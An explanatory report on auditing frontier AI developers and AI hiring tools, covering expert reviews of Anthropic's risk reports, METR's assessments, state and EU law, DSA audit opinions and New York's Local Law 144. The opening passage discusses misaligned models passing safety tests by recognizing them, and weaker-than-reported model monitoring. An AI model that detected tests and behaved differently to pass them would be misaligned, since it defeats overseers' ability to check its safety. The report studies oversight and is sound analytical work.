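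They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" because they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Passing a test is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably pass too. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is seriously misaligned. If 95 percent of safe models and 80 percent of misaligned ones would pass the tests, a pass lowers that chance only to about 8.6 percent. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which would make a misaligned model more likely to pass.

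The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, and they still cannot check whether the reviewers interpreted the examples correctly.

### How expert review differs from a criteria-based audit

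Jurkovic and colleagues judged whether Anthropic's argument was convincing and gave their own estimate of the risk, without a published list of requirements to check against. Other competent reviewers might weigh the same evidence differently. This is normal in expert review, but an audit criterion that allowed it would be defective. Jurkovic and colleagues could also question Anthropic's choice of methods, whereas an auditor with a fixed list might only have confirmed that the company carried out its planned tests.

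Expert reviewers can also accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. METR (2026) did so in May, after reviewing Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticized the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no." Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

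If the criterion had been that Anthropic's report must adequately support its conclusion, an auditor would have had to fail the report, even though the conclusion was probably right. An auditor testing whether the risk was very low could have used METR's outside evidence, but would have needed a definition of "very low" that other auditors would apply consistently. Expert review suits questions for which nobody can yet write such a definition, but it depends more on the reviewers' reputation because outsiders have no list of criteria against which to check their reasoning.

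### Reviewing compliance with a safety framework

A third-party compliance review is closer to a criteria-based audit. An outside reviewer decides whether a developer has done what its safety framework promises.

Suppose the framework requires the company to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before staff use it. The company supplies 12 test reports, each dated before staff began using the model. To check that the reports cover every new model, the reviewer should start from the computing records. If these show 14 completed training runs, the reviewer must find out whether the other two were abandoned experiments or produced untested models that staff now use.

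Reviewers can check many promises this way, such as whether the right committee approved a release or whether the company restricted access to the model's weights. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities are harder to check. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but it added that a factor above two was plausible. METR read the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

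METR also measured the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index of model capabilities had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. If a framework set a limit of twice the earlier rate, an honest auditor could have passed or failed the company depending on which analysis they used. The framework would need to specify the index, the baseline period and the calculation in advance.

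Companies seem to have commissioned few reviews of their compliance with safety frameworks. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covered it. Developers did commission tests of particular models, and some held ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports, but the certificates and reports mainly concern security and management.

A company can also comply fully with a weak framework. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to also compare the company's practices with the law and industry best practice, and to choose their own measures where the company's are poor. The auditor should state which standard the company failed, as with hiring criteria that go beyond the law.

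### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require an outside audit. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by stating that it used none. But it must follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A compliance review would provide useful evidence that the company had followed its framework. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

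Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act does not require an outside audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has a law that requires an outside audit.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, but it lets them do the evaluations themselves. The European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

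That duty requires model testing but does not require an audit of the company. Gomez and colleagues point out that the code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories may give this job to an internal audit team.

| | Outside audit of the company | Outside testing of models |
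|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Not required | Not required, but the company must disclose outside evaluators' involvement |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not required | Not required |
| EU, AI Act | Not required | Not required, but the Commission can order its own evaluation |
| EU, code of practice | Not required | Required of signatories, with exceptions |

Even an audit that checked compliance with all of these rules would miss some risks. Brundage and colleagues find that the two states' laws do not cover harms such as emotional dependence on AI, and that the EU code covers them only partly. The White House accord on outside auditors is a voluntary pledge.

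### The case against auditing now

Some researchers think it is too early to audit frontier developers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification and auditing puts "the cart before the horse." Companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. The good scores a company reports on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on them.

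This is a good reason not to certify a frontier model as safe. Auditors already have methods for checking release approvals, incident reports and access to model weights, so it is a weaker reason not to audit those. Gomez and colleagues note that ordinary IT and security auditors could do much of this work. But such audits reveal less about what a model can do, so companies should not advertise a good result as proof that the model is harmless.

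The supply of expert auditors is another constraint. METR's acceleration study took about 28 person-weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for just over eleven weeks, and addressed one main question. Studying ten such questions a year at each of the six companies in the White House accord would take 1,680 person-weeks, or about 35 people working 48 weeks each. That looks manageable for a field of a few hundred people, but most of them already have other work, and few know every subject. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hire specialists for each part. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR.

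More staff would not settle doubts about METR's independence. In October, Anthropic began to give a METR team access similar to its employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already objected that METR was understaffed and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Apart from free use of Anthropic's models, METR took no payment from the company for the acceleration study, which removes one conflict of interest. But a legal right of access would protect METR better than Anthropic's permission does.

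Secrecy limits what even a well-placed evaluator can tell the public. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and reveal that redactions had affected the evidence.

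Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries already handle such secrets. Companies considering a merger, for example, let a separate "clean team" examine sensitive information and keep it from people who could exploit it. An AI auditor could give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator, and publish a shorter version. That protects trade secrets, but the public must still trust the auditor's judgment. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Letting a second evaluator see the same material and publish any disagreement would therefore help.

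Brundage and colleagues write that audit conclusions can also become outdated within days or weeks. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review 97 days after the date Anthropic's report applied to, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 in the meantime. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss about two of every three releases.

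Auditing everything more often would be expensive and mostly unnecessary. A company's decision-making rules change slowly, so an auditor might examine them once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident should prompt an extra review, and software could continuously monitor changes to filters and settings. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include conditions under which it lapses. For example, an approval that assumed a model had no internet access would end on the day the company connected it. At AAL-1, the auditor would usually rely on the company to report that connection.

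## Writing the opinion, and what readers can do with it

An auditor's approval may lapse if a company connects its model to the internet, but that condition protects only readers who know about it. Employers and regulators rarely see the auditor's working papers, so they have to learn about the condition from the report.

### What a report should contain

Lam and colleagues argue that an external audit needs a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that readers can act on it. They add that most AI auditors publish neither outcomes nor procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. Readers then have to trust the auditor instead of the company, without being able to check either one.

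According to the legal text in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires auditors of very large online platforms to name the platform and themselves, give the period covered, summarize their main findings, list the outside parties they consulted and state an opinion. If the opinion is not positive, they must also recommend specific measures and a timeframe. ISAE 3000 also calls for the criteria, the level of assurance and a summary of the work. For an AI system, readers also need to know which version and settings the audit covered.

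Suppose an auditor examines the hiring software vendor against the 14 criteria of Lam and colleagues and a fifteenth, which requires a named manager to approve each release beforehand. The report might contain the following.

| Item | Example | Mistake a reader could make without it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Versions 1 to 14, at a cut-off of 70 points | Applying the result to version 16, or to a cut-off of 85 |
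| Period | January 1 to December 31, 2025 | Taking old data for current data |
| Criteria | The full text of all 15 | Thinking that the vendor had to reach a minimum impact ratio, when it only had to disclose one |
| Level of assurance | Reasonable for the impact ratios, limited for the risk assessment | Assuming that the auditor tested both equally thoroughly |
| Work done | Compared all 2,000 rows with the log; asked 20 customers for their own counts, of whom 12 replied | Assuming that the auditor would have noticed deleted records |
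| Exclusions | Age and disability; eight customers' counts | Assuming that the auditor checked everything |
| Results | 14 criteria met; approval criterion not met, because two of 14 approvals came late | Not knowing whether the failure matters for the reader's purpose |
| Opinion | Qualified | Having to guess what the results add up to |

Published audit reports tend to be weakest in describing the work the auditors did. Albert (2025) writes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that researchers consistently had trouble working out which methods and evidence the Digital Services Act (DSA) auditors had used. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that only some auditors gave their testing approach for each obligation. If an auditor writes only "we inspected supporting records", readers can't tell whether the auditor compared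 2,000 rows with a log or glanced at a summary.

### Four kinds of opinion

Financial auditors choose among four opinions based on whether they found a material problem or lacked enough evidence to rule one out, and whether the problem is pervasive. A pervasive problem is roughly one that undermines the financial statements as a whole.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | What an auditor of the hiring software might write |
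|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The auditor has enough evidence and found no material problem | The vendor met all 15 criteria, in all material respects, for versions 1 to 14 during 2025. |
| Qualified | There is a material problem, or a material gap in the evidence, but it is not pervasive | Except that a manager approved two of 14 releases late, the vendor met the criteria in all material respects. |
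| Adverse | There is a material and pervasive problem | The vendor did not meet the criteria. Its file omitted 100 rejected women, and the impact ratio was 0.73, not 0.81. |
| Disclaimer | The gap in the evidence could hide a material and pervasive problem | We express no opinion. The vendor had deleted its logs, and we could not establish whether its file was complete. |

The right opinion depends on how serious the failures are, not just on how many criteria failed. Deleting women from the data might affect only a few of the 15 criteria, but it affects the impact ratio, which is the figure most readers want, and it casts doubt on the vendor's other records, so an adverse opinion is reasonable. The two late approvals are less serious, provided the manager found nothing in the releases that should have stopped them.

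A disclaimer gives readers no assurance, though they can easily mistake it for mild approval. The auditor's reason for it may still be informative. A buyer should worry more about a vendor that deleted its logs than about one whose cloud host lost them in a fire.

Even an unqualified opinion covers only whether the criteria were met, so a vendor with an impact ratio of 0.5 could receive one. It would be false for the vendor to advertise on the basis of this opinion that it was "independently certified as fair."

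Other audit schemes would treat the two late approvals differently. Under Lam and colleagues' definition, a system must satisfy every criterion, so the vendor would fail. A DSA auditor would give a separate opinion on each obligation, and might give a negative one on approvals and positive ones on the rest. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the auditor would give no verdict.

### How platforms fare under the Digital Services Act

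Platforms pay for their own DSA audits. For each obligation, the auditor's opinion can be "positive," "positive with comments" or "negative," according to Google's (2025) response to an audit of its services. "Positive with comments" is more favorable than a qualified opinion, though it sounds like one. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), it means the auditor has reasonable assurance that the platform complied.

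KPMG compared the first two rounds of reports.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Reports with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Most platforms got a negative overall opinion even though they met most of their obligations. This is to be expected if failing a single obligation is usually enough for a negative overall opinion. A platform with 50 obligations and an independent 6 percent chance of failing each would fail at least one about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). The overall opinion therefore hardly distinguishes a platform with one late notice from one with serious failures throughout. The opinions on single obligations are more useful. For example, 43 percent of the 2025 reports gave a negative opinion on the duty to notify people promptly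 of decisions about content they had reported and tell them how to appeal.

In 2025, the pornography site Stripchat got the only fully positive result, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in 2024 but the highest share of them in 2025. Part of that change may come from how KPMG counted, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation in the article. One failure could therefore count several times.

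KPMG calls the overall trend a "steady improvement," but it audits platforms, including TikTok, so it has an interest in how the audits look. Its three percentages add up to 100, so they appear to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor stops giving an opinion on a difficult obligation, the share of negative opinions can fall without any change at the platform.

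X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on how a platform assessed and reduced systemic risks, such as threats to public health or civic debate. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation algorithms affected these risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing an open European Commission investigation, and then hired BDO. According to Albert, BDO gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was investigating.

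BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group reasons that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. For the same reason, Holznagel (2025) reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its first audit of Facebook. Holznagel argues that the law does not permit such gaps.

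The auditors' reasoning is weak. A disclaimer is appropriate when an auditor cannot get enough evidence, but EY wrote that Facebook's owner, Meta, had cooperated fully. A regulator might always know something an auditor does not, and FTI reached conclusions despite an open investigation. These disclaimers also leave readers without an audit opinion on the obligations where a regulator already suspects a problem.

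Auditors disagree on how an open investigation should affect the overall opinion. KPMG reports that X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion in 2025 because of the number of investigations, although all its conclusions on individual obligations were positive or positive with comments. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

The criteria in these reports are often thin as well. Holznagel found that EY mostly copied the text of the law and added Meta's own definitions of vague terms. EY had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation. For example, the law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook's threshold starts at seven violations in a year. Publishing that number lets readers object to it, but a positive opinion then partly means that Facebook met its own standard. EY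 also declined to give any assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, though many readers would have assumed this was a main purpose of the audit.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of the reports, which should make it easier to compare auditors' wording across platforms and years. The audits will also cover general-purpose AI, because the Commission added ChatGPT to the services under the strictest rules in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's auditors will have to decide what the law's broad duties on systemic risk require of a chatbot, or let OpenAI decide.

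### What happened under Local Law 144

The New York law relies on publicity, so it can work only if employers publish their audit results. Its supporters expected that job applicants and public pressure would then push employers toward fairer tools.

Few employers appear to publish their audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, or 4.6 percent, and the required notices to applicants from 13. Gerchick and colleagues searched for about 18 months and found audits for roughly 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that over 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, which often includes automated ranking.

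A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such software, or may use it in a way the law does not cover, and outsiders cannot tell which. Employers largely decide whether their tools fit the law's definition, so two employers could use the same model and reach opposite answers if one relies mainly on the score and the other treats it as one factor among many. The report may also be on a part of the website that the students did not check.

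The true compliance rate could therefore be almost anything. If 40 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, the 18 published reports would mean 45 percent compliance, but if 300 did, compliance would be 6 percent. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." Their search does measure how much an applicant can find, which is a fair test of a law that relies on public disclosure.

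*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) helps explain the low numbers. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, between July and December 2023, and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Interviews are good at uncovering such causes, but a sample of 16 people, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, cannot show how common each problem is. The interviews also took place in the law's first six months, and some auditors with published reports declined to take part.

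Employers may also keep bad results to themselves. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 percent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes the researchers' suspicion that lawyers advise some clients to risk a fine for not publishing, because plaintiffs could use a poor ratio against them in a discrimination lawsuit. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a ratio below 0.8. If 25 employers with ratios of at least 0.8 publish them and only one with a lower ratio does, 25 of the 26 published audits, or 96 percent, will show a ratio of at least 0.8. The published ratios are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

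Whether employers can safely stay silent depends on enforcement. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP, the responsible city agency, enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP had received very few complaints, but these test results make the low number poor evidence that employers were complying.

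DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. Since the companies were the same, the difference is strong evidence that DCWP missed problems. It can't be used to estimate how many New York employers break the law, because the companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had already published audits, which left out employers that had published nothing. The 17 issues are also only potential violations, and one company may account for several.

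DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. But it declined to study why complaints were rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Enforcement may still become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities.

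The DSA avoids one of these problems because the Commission publishes a list of the services that need an audit. KPMG could therefore name two designated services, Temu and XNXX, that had published no audit report by December 2025. Nobody can make such a list for New York without knowing which employers use which tools. If the city required employers to register covered tools and send their audits to a public archive, researchers and DCWP could see which audits were missing. An employer could still claim that its tool was exempt, but it would have to make that claim to a regulator.

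Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify people about automated hiring tools but does not require bias audits, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers a reason to test their tools but not to publish the results.

### How an opinion goes out of date

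A financial audit describes the past. If a company had €10 million in the bank on December 31, that remains true however much it spends in January. Someone choosing hiring software wants to know how it will treat next month's applicants, so an audit opinion that is correct about last year can still mislead them.

The hiring vendor released 14 versions in a year, about one every 26 days. If the auditor signs the report three months after the year ends, the vendor will probably have released three or four more by then. The impact ratio of 0.73 is also an average over all 14 versions, and the last one may have been better or worse.

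The software can change without a new version number. Suppose it sends each application to another company's language model with written instructions (the prompt). If an employee adds a sentence telling the model to prefer applicants without career breaks, the selection rate for women could fall. The model's supplier could also replace the model. The auditor's report should therefore identify the prompt and the underlying model as well as the vendor's version number.

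The result can change even if the software stays the same. In the vendor's data, one customer's ratio was 0.53 and the others' combined ratio was 1.0. If the first customer gets twice as many applicants and each customer's selection rates stay the same, the totals become 450 of 1,400 men and 340 of 1,600 women selected, and the overall ratio falls from 0.73 to 0.66.

An expiry date, such as Local Law 144's one-year limit, is the simplest way to stop an employer from relying on the same audit forever, but it does not account for changes within the year. Gerchick and colleagues also noticed that employers and auditors often posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results and left readers unable to see whether a tool's ratio was getting worse.

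Vendors with SOC 2 reports often give customers a "bridge letter," in which the vendor's managers state that its controls have not materially changed since the audit period ended. The auditor has not checked this statement, so customers who rely on it are trusting the vendor alone.

An auditor can also list events that end the opinion early. For the hiring software, these might be a new underlying model, any change to the prompt, or a cut-off below 65 or above 75 points. Such conditions are better than an expiry date because they are tied to changes that could alter the result. However, the vendor will usually be the first to know of such a change and has little reason to disclose that its certificate is void. Cunningham and Witt advise employers to require vendors by contract to notify them of changes, which at least makes failure to do so a breach of contract.

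Repeat testing can reveal changes that nobody reported, but a small vendor may not have enough data to test often. With 2,000 applicants a year, about 83 men and 83 women apply each month. At the selection rates in the vendor's file, the 95 percent interval for one month's impact ratio would run from about 0.44 to 1.23, compared with 0.63 to 0.85 for the whole year. A monthly ratio of 0.6 could therefore be due to chance, and a ratio of 0.9 could occur despite a real problem.

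The vendor can check changes to the software faster by running each new version on the same 2,000 stored applications. If the old version advanced 220 women and the new one advances 190, the difference does not come from a change in who applied, though some of it may be random if the software can give different answers to the same application. The vendor could adjust the software to do well on those applications, so an outside tester should hold them and replace them from time to time. This method cannot detect a change in the customers or applicants. That requires live data, which takes longer to collect.

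### Questions to ask about a report

Buyers are most likely to get answers before they sign a contract. Regulators can usually demand answers, and they can compare them across many companies.

| Question | Failure it could expose |
|---|---|
| Which version, prompt and settings did the auditor examine, and are they the ones customers use now? | The vendor sells version 16 on the strength of an audit of versions 1 to 14 |
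| Could a biased or unsafe system have met every criterion? | The criteria require the company to disclose a bad result but not to correct it |
| Who defined the vague terms in the criteria? | The company meets a standard that it set for itself |
| On which requirements did the auditor reach no conclusion, and why? | The report is silent about the obligations that a regulator is investigating |
| What did the auditor compare the company's records with, and who supplied it? | Someone deleted rejected applicants before submitting the file |
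| How many records did the auditor check, and who chose them? | The company picked records that it knew were correct |
| Has the company changed auditors, and what did the previous one conclude? | The company replaced a critical auditor with a more lenient one |
| Where are the earlier reports? | The same problem comes back every year, or the results are getting worse |
| What would end this opinion early, and who has to tell customers? | The company changed its model in March and still displays the certificate in November |
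| For a regulator: which companies should have published a report but have not? | Companies with bad results stay silent |
| For a regulator: do the auditor's reports on different clients describe the same test results in the same words? | The auditor filled in a template instead of testing, as an anonymous accuser alleged of SOC 2 reports prepared with Delve's software |
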